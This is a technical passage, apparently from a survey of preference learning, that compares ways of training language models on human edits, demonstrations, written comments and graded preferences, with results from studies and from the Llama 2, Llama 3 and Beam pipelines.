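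However, the assumption is hard to believe. The penalty for drifting makes the ideal system's probabilities depend partly on the original model's. Suppose two versions have the same expected cost, but the original model is 100 times as likely to write the first. The balance equation then requires people to change the second into the first 100 times as often as the reverse, even though they don't know which version the model is more likely to write. The paper's example of edits that satisfy the equation avoids this problem by leaving the original model's probabilities out of the ideal system.

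### What the theory predicts

Misra and colleagues prove how much data each method needs to come close to the ideal system. For imitation, the result depends on γ, the lowest probability, across all drafts, that a person edits a draft into the best possible response. The distance between two systems is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses. Editing a system's drafts multiplies its distance from the ideal by at most 1 − γ. If the original model is 0.6 from the ideal and γ is 0.25, a model trained to imitate unlimited edits may still be 0.45 away.

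DPO's guarantee has no such floor, so DPO can still reach the ideal when edits are partial. But the guarantee relies on the balance equation, and the amount of data DPO needs depends on how well the logged pairs cover the responses a trained model might write. Learning from cost doesn't require the balance equation. It works best when the original model already produces good responses fairly often and editing cost is a simple function of the draft.

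All three results give an amount of data that is sufficient but may not be necessary, so they don't prove that one method will beat another in a given case. They do suggest that performance should drop more with imitation than with DPO when people fix only some of what is wrong.

### Results with simulated users

The experiments used two tasks from Gao and colleagues, summarising documents and writing emails from notes. The user's preferences depended on the type of document, which the assistant had to work out. In Gao and colleagues' version, for example, the user wanted news retold as a story for young children, and wanted emails to superiors about research papers to be structured and respectful.

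A language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Misra and colleagues collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two kinds of user. A strong user edited the draft to satisfy every preference listed for that type of document, while a weak user edited it to satisfy only some of them. The ideal response was the same for both. In the test, a strong user edited 200 new drafts for each task.

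Misra and colleagues didn't train a model on cost because the method was hard to implement, so the experiments compare only two of the three uses. They also tried two combinations. The first added the imitation loss to the DPO loss. The second chose during the test among three models, one trained by imitation, one by DPO and one on the combined loss. It increasingly picked the model whose drafts had needed the least editing, while occasionally trying the others again.

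The table shows the average edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better. A score can exceed 1 if the user adds a lot of text.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edit pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
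| Combined loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitating the strong user greatly reduced editing, but imitating the weak user barely helped. On emails, DPO did equally well with either user's edits. Both results fit the theory, but it doesn't explain why DPO on the strong user's edits made summaries worse than no training.

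Problems with DPO itself may have contributed. Models trained with DPO or the combined loss tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim their output. The researchers also chose each method's training settings by the probability the model assigned to held-out edits. Imitation trains the model to maximise the probability of edits, so this criterion may have selected poor settings for DPO.

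*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a model has a DPO loss of zero even though it writes the preferred response only 20% of the time. It never writes the rejected response, and it writes some third response the other 80% of the time. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) warns that DPO can make preferred responses less likely, especially when the two responses differ only slightly, so edit pairs may be particularly prone to this kind of failure. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, used a version of DPO with an extra penalty for such drops. Adding an imitation loss should also help, since it directly raises the probability of the edited text. This may be why the combined loss did so well on summaries.

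On emails, though, the combined loss was no better than DPO with the strong user's edits, and with the weak user's edits it was clearly worse. The paper recommends choosing among trained models because this had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method, but that gap was 0.159, only slightly smaller than the combined loss's 0.161. With the strong user's edits to emails, choosing among models scored slightly worse than all three of the models being chosen from, which can only be chance. Each figure is an average of three runs.

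A further test used a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B, as the user who edited the new drafts. Every score improved, including that of the untrained model, and most of the patterns held. The combined loss was best in three of the four settings, scoring 0.18 and 0.26 on summaries and 0.24 on emails after training on the strong user's edits. DPO was still best on emails after training on the weak user's edits, at 0.30. On summaries, imitation and DPO now scored almost the same after training on the weak user's edits, at 0.77 and 0.78, so the evidence that training on pairs works better with partial edits comes mainly from the emails.

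The new user had the same preferences as the old one, so this tests whether the methods can handle different editing habits, not different preferences. Simulated users also edit for fewer reasons than people, who correct facts, get tired and let small faults pass. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 always changed something when they asked it to edit a draft, even if the draft already satisfied every preference, so they had to ask it first whether the draft needed editing.

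### When a pair is the safer reading

The argument for converting edits to pairs is that people often stop editing before a text is ideal. Shivaswamy and Joachims, in *Coactive Learning*, proposed treating a user's correction as a slight improvement, not necessarily the best possible answer. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*.

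They measure the quality of an edit by the fraction α of the possible improvement that it achieves. If a draft has a reward of 2, the ideal response has 10 and the edited version has 4, then α is 1/4. They prove that, if every edit achieves at least a fraction α of the possible improvement apart from an error ξ,

average shortfall from the ideal ≤ (average ξ + average loss of the pairwise learner) / α.

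The learner's loss measures the difference in reward between the two responses in the pairs it ranks wrongly. Edits that close a quarter of the gap therefore give a guarantee four times weaker than perfect corrections would. But the shortfall still shrinks towards zero if the errors become negligible and the learner gets better at ranking. A model that imitated the edited versions would instead learn to write responses with a reward of 4.

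This advantage is smaller if editing continues, because imitation can also improve over several rounds. In Misra and colleagues' theory, a designer can train on people's edits, collect edits of the new model's drafts and train again. If γ is 0.25, the distance from the ideal falls from 0.6 to at most 0.45 after the first round, 0.34 after the second and 0.25 after the third.

Edit pairs may also teach more than pairs in which the model wrote both responses. If the model never generates a request for a repair date, choices between its own drafts can't teach it to make one, but an edit that adds the request can. Tucker and colleagues report that a model trained on improved responses learned faster than one trained on choices between its own responses. This held for film reviews, summaries and assistant answers, even when the improvements were small or noisy.

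In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give clearer evidence that training on a pair of responses can help a model even when imitating the better response would harm it. They took pairs of responses from models weaker than the ones they wanted to train, then compared imitating the better response with running DPO on the pair. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

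| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Imitating the better response | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

DPO improved performance slightly, while imitation reduced it substantially. In another test, the 8B model improved slightly, to 64.3, when the researchers trained it to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, and got worse when they reversed the labels. Geng and colleagues suggest human edits of weak outputs as a future source of such pairs, but they did not test this.

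One of their experiments also shows the main danger of pairs, which is that a pair gives the direction of an improvement but not where to stop. The 3B model normally used about six bold headings per response. After it was trained to imitate responses with three headings, it used 4.4. After it was trained with DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two, it used 81, turning almost every word into a heading. The lack of a stopping point is useful if the person's edit was only a first step, but harmful if they wanted exactly three headings. Turning a push to a robot arm into a pair loses the same information.

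Combining imitation with DPO is a reasonable compromise, because imitation keeps the model near the edited text while the pair steers it away from the original. Training can still fail, however. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes structural edits to records of an AI agent's work that left the agent's final answer unchanged. The researchers ranked each edited record above the original and trained on a combined loss. When they started from a model that had imitated the unedited records, most kinds of edit made the agent much cheaper to run, but one kind made training diverge.

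### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

For demonstrations, the standard pipeline imitates first and learns from comparisons later, so the reward model never sees the demonstrations. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes information about the reward. Their method, AIHF, looks for a reward function r that maximises

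w · average log π_r(demonstration) + average log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where π_r is the language model that would result from training on r, and w sets the weight of the demonstrations. If w is zero, this reduces to fitting a reward model to comparisons and then training on it, as in ordinary RLHF.

In an invented example of why joint learning might help, 900 of 1,000 demonstrations give answer A and the rest give B, but B wins three of the four comparisons. The standard pipeline first learns from the demonstrations to give A with odds of 9 to 1. It then multiplies those odds by 1/3 because of the comparisons, so it gives A 75% of the time. In AIHF, w can reflect how much data there is of each kind. If w is 250, the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons, AIHF gives A about 90% of the time, because four comparisons are little evidence next to 1,000 demonstrations.

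AIHF alternates between improving the language model and updating the reward. For each demonstration, it raises the demonstration's reward and lowers the reward of a response the current model has just written. Although this update uses two responses, it follows from treating the demonstration as a choice among all possible responses, with the model's response serving as a sample of the alternatives.

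With a real pairwise loss, the update shrinks as the gap in reward between the two responses widens, and at a gap of 3 it is about 5% of its maximum. AIHF's update for a demonstration doesn't shrink in this way. Its increases and decreases balance only when the model's responses resemble the demonstrations.

Li and colleagues tested AIHF on a 1-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons, and scored the results with a separate reward model. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons, and averaged its scores on six benchmarks.

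| Method | 1B, 5,000 comparisons | 1B, 10,000 comparisons | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 0.71 | 0.90 | 61.7 |
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2 |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 0.62 | 0.65 | 62.1 |
| SPIN: demonstrations ranked above model outputs | 0.63 | 0.63 | 60.4 |
| Imitation loss plus DPO | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3 |
| SPIN-style pairs plus comparisons | 0.64 | 0.67 | 64.5 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8 |

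AIHF had a large lead with the smaller model. With the larger model, it beat the two simpler ways of combining demonstrations and comparisons by half a point or less. The 7B figure for RLHF comes from Zephyr, which its developers trained with DPO, so there was no conventional RLHF baseline at that size.

Li and colleagues also compared the 7B model's reward models on RewardBench. Adding demonstrations raised the average score from 71.2 to 72.6. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 69.2 to 76.8.

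For the smaller model's demonstrations, Li and colleagues used 10,000 preferred responses from a dataset of comparisons, rather than answers that people had written from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that AIHF makes good use of such data, but gives little evidence about what human-written demonstrations would add.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of training methods, describes AIHF as connecting imitation learning with reinforcement learning. The combined loss that Misra and colleagues used is a simpler alternative because it needs neither a reward model nor repeated rounds of reinforcement learning.

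### Ranking demonstrations above the model's outputs

SPIN turns each demonstration into a pair by labeling it as better than the model's own response to the same prompt. Shaikh and colleagues used similar pairs to adapt a model to one person with fewer than ten demonstrations. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) also pairs reference texts with a model's continuations.

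Li and colleagues' results give some idea of how much is lost in this conversion, because AIHF and the method that adds SPIN-style pairs to comparisons learn from the same demonstrations and comparisons. The method with added pairs scored little more than half as high as AIHF on the smaller model, but almost the same on the larger one. Part of the gap may also arise because AIHF trains a separate reward model and keeps using it to score new responses, while the method with added pairs trains the language model directly.

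These pairs also become less useful as the model improves. Once its responses are indistinguishable from the demonstrations, the model can learn nothing more from the pairs. If its responses become better than the demonstrations, the labels wrongly favor the demonstrations, and training on them makes the model worse. Edits are less vulnerable to this problem because the person only has to improve the model's draft, and someone who could never have written the draft may still notice that it gets a date wrong.

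## Language-model experiments with written comments

A written comment can include the reason for a change, which an edit leaves out. Suppose a user asks an assistant when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes. The assistant replies, "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes, so it arrives at 16:05." The user comments, "95 minutes is 1 hour 35, so it should be 16:15."

A designer who uses this comment only to pick a winner needs a second answer. If the second answer gives 16:15, it wins, and the training data gains two answers and a label. The label would be the same if she had found the first answer too curt, so a reward model would need many such pairs to learn that the arithmetic was the problem. If the second answer contains the same mistake, her comment gives no reason to prefer either one, so the conversion discards it.

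Suppose an answer has eight sentences, and a comment identifies one faulty sentence and which of four kinds of fault it has. If all 32 combinations are equally likely, the comment carries five bits of information, not counting any remedy it suggests. A pairwise preference label carries at most one bit. Scores have a similar weakness. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reader of fantasy novels. One system recommends finance books to her, and another recommends fantasy books she has already read. Both get the same low score, although only the first should change genre.

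Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods by how much they compress comments, from keeping the whole text to reducing it to one number. Methods that keep the text rely on a language model that can read a comment and act on it. Many experiments show that these methods work, but only a few compare them with training on the same feedback reduced to pairs or scores, a comparison needed to measure what the reduction loses.

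### Training on the second attempt

A chatbot can often fix its answer once someone has pointed out the mistake, but the lesson lasts only for that conversation. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, make it permanent by self-distillation, in which a model learns to do without help what it can already do with help. The model answers a prompt x, a judge comments, and the model writes a second answer with the comment in view. Training then makes the second answer more likely in response to the original prompt alone. The size of the change is proportional to

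R(x, second answer) − average R(x, first answers),

where R is a reward and the average covers several first answers to the same prompt. A more usual rule would subtract the average reward of the second answers, but this would waste the most effective comments. If two of eight first answers are right and all eight second answers are, the usual rule gives every second answer a weight of zero, while this one gives it 0.75.

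Their other method trains the model to predict the judge's comment c on an answer y to prompt x, by adding a loss of −log π(c | x, y) to ordinary reinforcement learning. Predicting criticism is a different skill from answering well, but it helps when success is rare, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand gets almost no information from rewards, while every failure still receives a comment. After this training, the model can also criticise and revise its own drafts without the judge, though the improvement levels off after a few rounds.

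Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on comments from a much larger model, Qwen3 235B. Their main baseline was GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a second version of GRPO, the model also saw comments and made second attempts, but training treated the comments only as extra context. The table shows performance on first attempts, made without comments.

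| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with second attempts | Self-distillation | Predicting comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Story writing (LitBench, out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

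The gains are very large on puzzles and modest in mathematics. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, the gain over GRPO is about one problem. Showing the model comments during training did little to improve its first attempts unless the training objective used the comments.

GRPO learned from rewards alone, so these figures show the benefit of adding a large model's comments, not what is lost by compressing them. Some of the benefit may come from knowledge the larger model included in its comments. An ablation by Song and colleagues comes closer to measuring the loss. They replaced each comment with a sentence stating only whether the previous answer was correct, and kept the rest of the self-distillation procedure. The model did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the comments mattered, at least when a capable model wrote them.

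*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) combines self-distillation with feedback prediction in AI agents and reports that each makes the other more effective. The feedback is the environment's response to the agent's actions, so the paper doesn't test human comments.

### Finding the fault word by word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, learn from a user's next message without generating a second answer. They run the model over its original answer twice, once with the user's message in view and once without, and give each word the score

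log π(word | prompt, user's message, earlier words) − log π(word | prompt, earlier words).

Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers YES but adds a needless explanation, and the user complains. When the model is given the complaint, YES remains likely, but further text after it becomes unlikely. If the probability of the comma after YES falls from 0.6 to 0.03, the comma's score is −3. Training therefore changes the part of the answer that caused the complaint, and the designer doesn't need a second answer for comparison.

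Another experiment used comments written by people, drawn from 14,000 real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that contained about 50,000 follow-up messages. Training on them raised Qwen3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its creative-writing score from 13.7 to 16.2. The smaller Qwen3 4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard technical prompts. Two other models gained about a point on AlpacaEval. The main results compare each model only with itself before training, so they show that ordinary complaints can be used for training, but not that they work better than preference pairs built from the same conversations.

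Feedback seems to help a good deal more when it shows where an answer went wrong. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a small model on 282 mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback. Its average accuracy on new problems was 19.7% with right-or-wrong rewards, 30.6% when the helper text was a reference solution, and 35.8% when it was a step-by-step critique of the model's own work. The reference solution lowered the scores of words throughout the model's answer, even in correct steps, because it phrased everything differently, while the critique lowered them mainly around the error.

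The five-point lead of critiques over solutions is weak evidence, because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers reported each method's best result during training. The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, also saw the reference solution, which the right-or-wrong baseline never used. The critic copied every correct step word for word and rewrote only the faulty ones. When it merely noted that a step was correct, training pushed the model being trained away from its own correct reasoning. Few people would comment this way, so a human comment might need rewriting before this method could use it.

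### Answers labelled with their comments

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, need no second attempt either. They place each comment before the prompt and train the model to produce the answer that earned it, maximising the average of log π(y | x, c). The model learns which answers attract which comments. To get a good answer, a user puts a favourable comment in front of a new prompt. With enough training, the probability of each answer is then

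π(y | x, favourable comment) ∝ π₀(y | x) · P(favourable comment | x, y),

where π₀ is the original model. Suppose the original model's answers are correct and concise 10% of the time, correct but long-winded 50% of the time and wrong 40% of the time. If a reviewer would write "correct and concise" about 80% of the first kind, 10% of the second and none of the third, the trained model gives a correct, concise answer about 62% of the time. Mixed comments such as "correct but long-winded" are useful too, and nobody has to decide whether they count as praise.

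In a second stage, the model answers new prompts, each preceded by a favourable comment. A judge then comments on the answers, and the model trains on them labelled with the judge's comments instead of the favourable ones.

Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano write a comment and a numerical score for each answer in a single response. They trained one model on the comments and another on the scores with GRPO. The baseline is unusually well matched because both models learned from the same judge's opinion. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B.

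| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO on scores | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct answers, then GRPO on scores | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, first stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

Comments beat the best use of scores by only 0.3 points in each column, so reducing a comment to a number lowered performance very little on these tasks. This is expected when benchmarks count only correct answers, because a single number can convey whether an answer is right.

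The model had learned more from the comments than these benchmarks measure. On MATH500, its accuracy was 68.5% when the comment in front of the prompt was favourable and 17.1% when it was scathing. When the comment mentioned superfluous code, 74% of its answers contained code, compared with 23% under the favourable comment. A model trained on scores couldn't have learned to make such distinctions on request. Their usefulness depends on the task, and they probably matter more for writing an email to a landlord than for doing arithmetic.

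### Adding reasons to a comparison

In *Feedback Descent*, Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) use comments to improve a single text instead of a model's weights. A language model proposes a new version, and an evaluator chooses between it and the best version so far and explains the choice. The chosen version becomes the new best, and the language model uses the explanation, along with earlier ones, to guide its next proposal.

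Lee and colleagues compare learning from written comments and learning from comparisons alone to walking downhill with and without a sense of the slope. Under idealised assumptions, the number of steps needed doesn't depend on how many features of the text can vary when comments give a direction, but grows exponentially with that number when only comparisons are available. They offer this as motivation, not as a guarantee for real text.

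Their most informative test was a search for drug-like molecules, which chemists can write as strings of characters. Software scored each molecule on how well it should bind to a protein and how suitable it looked as a drug. The comments described the molecule's chemical properties, predicted binding and resemblance to known compounds. The researchers then repeated the search without parts of this feedback.

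| Feedback available to the language model | Average score over six proteins |
|---|---|
| Comparisons and comments | 9.91 |
| Comparisons only | 8.17 |
| None, keeping the best of many independent attempts | 8.13 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

A score of 9.24 would beat 99.9% of the molecules in a database of 260,000. Comparisons alone were hardly better than no feedback. The second row used the same task and language model with the comments removed, so the gap of 1.74 directly measures what was lost by keeping only the winner. One protein accounts for much of this gap, and without it the average gap is 1.14. The comments also contained chemical facts that few annotators could supply, so the loss might be smaller with human opinions.

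Song and colleagues tried the same method. On Knights and Knaves, its accuracy was 5.5%, slightly below the untrained model's. In story writing, it scored 8.3, well above GRPO's 6.8. Improving a text this way may be enough to convey what a judge likes, but it can't give a model a skill that requires changing its weights.

### Human comments and reward models

The experiments described so far mostly used comments from models or software, but people wrote the comments in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. The dataset has about 41,000 prompts with two responses each, and up to three people wrote 50 to 250 words about each response. The annotators for its predecessor also justified their preferences in writing, but researchers have used HelpSteer3 to test what such text adds to a reward model.

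In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned the comments into yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a response was accurate or its code readable. A language model extracted each criterion and had to quote the words that supported it. A reward model then learned to predict whether a response meets a given criterion. The researchers report that reward models trained this way can outperform Bradley-Terry models trained on matched data. Users can also choose which criterion to apply, which an ordinary reward model doesn't allow.

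This is still a conversion, though it loses less of the feedback. It keeps the standard that the annotator applied but loses where the fault was and how to fix it. Of the 1.2 million criteria that the language model extracted, only about 100,000 remained, mainly because the researchers required all the annotators of a response to have raised a similar point. That rule removes idiosyncratic opinions, but also any fault that only one careful annotator noticed.

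*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same human comments to check reward models' reasons. Some reward models write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Developers usually reward them only for choosing correctly, which a model can do half the time by guessing. The researchers compared models' critiques with human ones and found that correct choices came with flawed critiques 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model built for the task. In mathematics, by contrast, correct answers very rarely came with invalid working, because there are so many possible wrong answers that a guess is unlikely to be right.

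Their training method gives a well-formed critique a reward of

A choice scores 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is right, and 1 + λ if it is right and the critique matches the human one.

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. GPT-5-mini extracts the main points of each critique and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's points that the person also made with the share of the person's points that the model also made. The critiques match if the score exceeds 0.5. If a person made two points and the model made three, one shared point gives a score of 0.4 and earns no bonus, while two shared points give 0.8.

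Most preference datasets have no human comments, so the researchers trained another model to predict the reward from HelpSteer3 and applied it to the rest of their 164,000 pairs, updating it during training. When they gave the bonus only where comments existed, the results were worse than with no bonus.

An ablation removed the bonus but kept the data and settings the same, so it compared human comments with the same judgements reduced to pairs. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The paper gives the first figure as 64.8%, which doesn't match the columns in its table. The gain was small but appeared on every benchmark.

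The difference was larger when the reward models were used to train a chatbot or select answers. Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter chatbot and had four AI judges compare the results. The chatbot trained with the critique-supervised reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its responses were shorter, so a preference for longer responses doesn't explain the result. In a coding test, the base model solved 77% of problems. Using the ordinary reward model to pick the best of eight answers lowered this to 75%, while using the critique-supervised one raised it to 86%. A reward model that makes correct judgements for the wrong reasons may do well on a benchmark but favour bad answers when it has many to choose from.

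This is the strongest evidence that discarding people's reasons loses useful information. The comments helped a model learn to make better pairwise judgements, but they didn't replace the pairs.

### Time, mistakes and misreadings

Writing a comment takes longer than choosing between two responses. Typing 50 words takes most people about a minute, and they have to think first. Comparing two texts takes longer than the few seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent on two clips, but an annotator could still judge several pairs in the time it takes to write one HelpSteer3 comment. None of these experiments held human time constant, so they don't show that a fixed amount of it is better spent on comments. The extra time matters less when people comment anyway, as they do in chat logs, or when a modest number of human comments can train a model to produce the rest.

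People also write vague comments. Luo and colleagues had GPT-5-nano imitate both casual users and professional reviewers. Training on the casual comments raised accuracy in mathematics from 27.0% to 32.8%, while training on the professional ones raised it to 35.3%. The vague comments therefore still helped, but less than the professional ones. Real users, however, are likely to be less consistent than a model imitating them.

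Even accurate comments can cause problems if training rewards the wrong thing. When Luo and colleagues included comments about length, the model wrote shorter answers, received praise for being concise, and then wrote even shorter ones. Training was unstable until they removed such comments.

Irrelevant comments do more damage. When Lee and colleagues shuffled a quarter of the comments in the search for molecules, the average score over three proteins fell from 10.1 to 8.9, and when they shuffled all of them it fell to 7.3. With half shuffled it was 9.3, so chance clearly affects these figures. A plausible but mistaken comment may be worse than a shuffled one, because it is harder to recognise. A pair has an advantage when someone is right that an answer is bad but wrong about why. The pair made from her judgement would be correct, while a model trained on her explanation would learn her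 mistake.

A comment is useful only if a model interprets it correctly. Three volunteers checked a sample of the criteria extracted for *RLBFF* and upheld 89% of them by majority, so even a strong model misread some comments. Tayal and colleagues note that models can misidentify the cause of a problem even when a software tool has reported it accurately. Song and colleagues' self-distillation is partly protected against such errors because the reward measures whether the second answer is better. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method has no such check and relies on the model's reaction to whatever the user wrote.

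A pairwise judgement can provide the check where no program can. In Feedback Descent, a misguided revision loses the comparison. Wang and colleagues tested such a check by removing it, so that the reward model received the bonus for matching critiques even when it had chosen the wrong response. Average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving late in training.

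## Evidence from published training pipelines and deployed assistants

Companies that train assistants for the public often collect more than a choice between two answers. Their annotators grade the strength of a preference, edit drafts or mark separate qualities, and their users press feedback buttons and complain. The companies' reports show how much of this feedback enters the training loss, but the companies seldom test the alternatives, and each decides what to disclose. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Outsiders also don't know how developers of the latest models balance human and AI preferences.

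### Graded preferences and safety labels in Llama 2

Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The researchers chose this format mainly to collect a wide variety of prompts. They stopped collecting handwritten demonstrations at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's responses were often as good as the handwritten ones, which suggested that comparisons were a better use of annotators' time.

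Meta added a margin to the reward model's loss based on the strength of each preference. Wang and colleagues later tested the same form of margin on NVIDIA's data. Meta tried small margins (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels of strength) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table shows how often the helpfulness reward model's preferences matched the annotators' choices.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | All pairs |
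|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

Average accuracy rose by half a point at most. The gain was larger on clear preferences, which Meta's researchers consider the most important. The margin also pushed reward scores towards two extremes. If a response is rated significantly better and its reward is already 3 higher, the loss with the large margin is still 0.69, so training keeps widening the gap. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. They tested only the reward model's accuracy, so the results don't show whether the margin led to a better chatbot.

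Safety labels made a bigger difference. In safety comparisons, annotators also recorded whether each response was safe, and in 35% of the pairs neither was. A pairwise loss can't represent this, so Meta trained a separate reward model for safety and added a term to its loss that used the labels. With the added term, the model caught 90.4% of unsafe responses at a fixed threshold, up from 73.0%, while its accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The comparison doesn't include false alarms, so part of the gain in unsafe responses caught could come from the model calling more responses unsafe. Even so, this is the clearest case in a developer's own report of a simple extra label restoring information that pairs had left out.

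### Edited responses in Llama 3

A year later, Meta dropped the margin. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its benefit diminished as the data grew, but the paper gives no figures. Annotators still graded their preferences on four levels, and Meta used the grades to filter the training data, keeping pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the rest. This filtering may also have made the margin less useful, since it removed most of the variation in preference strength.

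The filter can exaggerate differences in reward, a problem the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose one response has a reward 1 higher than another, and annotators choose among the four levels according to the threshold model of Afsharrad and colleagues, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The better response then wins 73% of all comparisons but 83% of those the filter keeps. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the kept pairs would estimate the gap as 1.6 instead of 1. The filter also discards more judgements as a model improves. In Meta's data for Llama 2, the share of near-ties grew from batch to batch because annotators were choosing between increasingly similar responses.

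For some prompts, Meta also asked annotators to improve the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what was wrong and letting it revise. Meta then trained the reward model to rank the edited response above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one. Like an ordinary pair of original and edited responses, this ranking preserves the correction, and the added comparison with the rejected response shows that the original choice was good but not ideal. The reward model's loss doesn't use the annotator's instructions to the model, and it treats the model's revision the same as a human edit.

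Meta did not publish a test of the reward model with and without the edited responses, so their value in this pipeline is unknown. When Meta trained the language model with DPO, it added an imitation loss on the preferred responses with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop them from becoming less probable. Later controlled experiments on edits give some support to combining DPO with an imitation loss.

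### UltraFeedback's scores as pairs

Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback to avoid the cost of human data. One popular source was UltraFeedback, a public dataset containing the GPT-4 ratings used to train Zephyr. Work derived from it commonly paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

Averaging the marks for different qualities before choosing a winner can favour a response that is worse on an important quality. A response marked 5 for helpfulness, 5 for following instructions and 2 for truthfulness has a mean of 4, so it beats one marked 4, 4 and 3. The resulting pair teaches the model to prefer the less truthful response. The averaging causes this, not the pairwise format, because a designer could make a separate pair for each quality and train a separate reward model on each set. Meta did something similar for Llama 2, with one reward model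 for helpfulness and another for safety. UltraFeedback's original marks are public, so later developers can choose a different rule, which they could not do with only the pairs.

### Ratings and rubrics in a 2026 pipeline

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects both ratings and comparisons. While the company was developing Beam, its first open-weight model, annotators judged new responses to 200 to 300 prompts every two weeks. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and compared it with another model's response. Five people labelled each pair, and the company averaged the three judgements that agreed most.

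A statistical analysis found one dominant factor behind the nine ratings, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. Reflection AI takes this as support for the Bradley-Terry model. The result does suggest that a single number per response is adequate for most of these prompts. But annotators who like a response may rate it higher on every quality, and qualities could conflict seriously on a few prompts even if the correlation across all prompts is high. The analysis also doesn't test whether people's errors follow the logistic formula.

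The separate ratings were still useful. Annotators cared most about coverage when they judged early, weak versions of Beam, and focus mattered more later. Reflection AI used the new labels to recalibrate the AI judges it used in place of people. With comparisons alone, the company could have seen that its judges and annotators increasingly disagreed, but it would have had to guess which quality had become more important.

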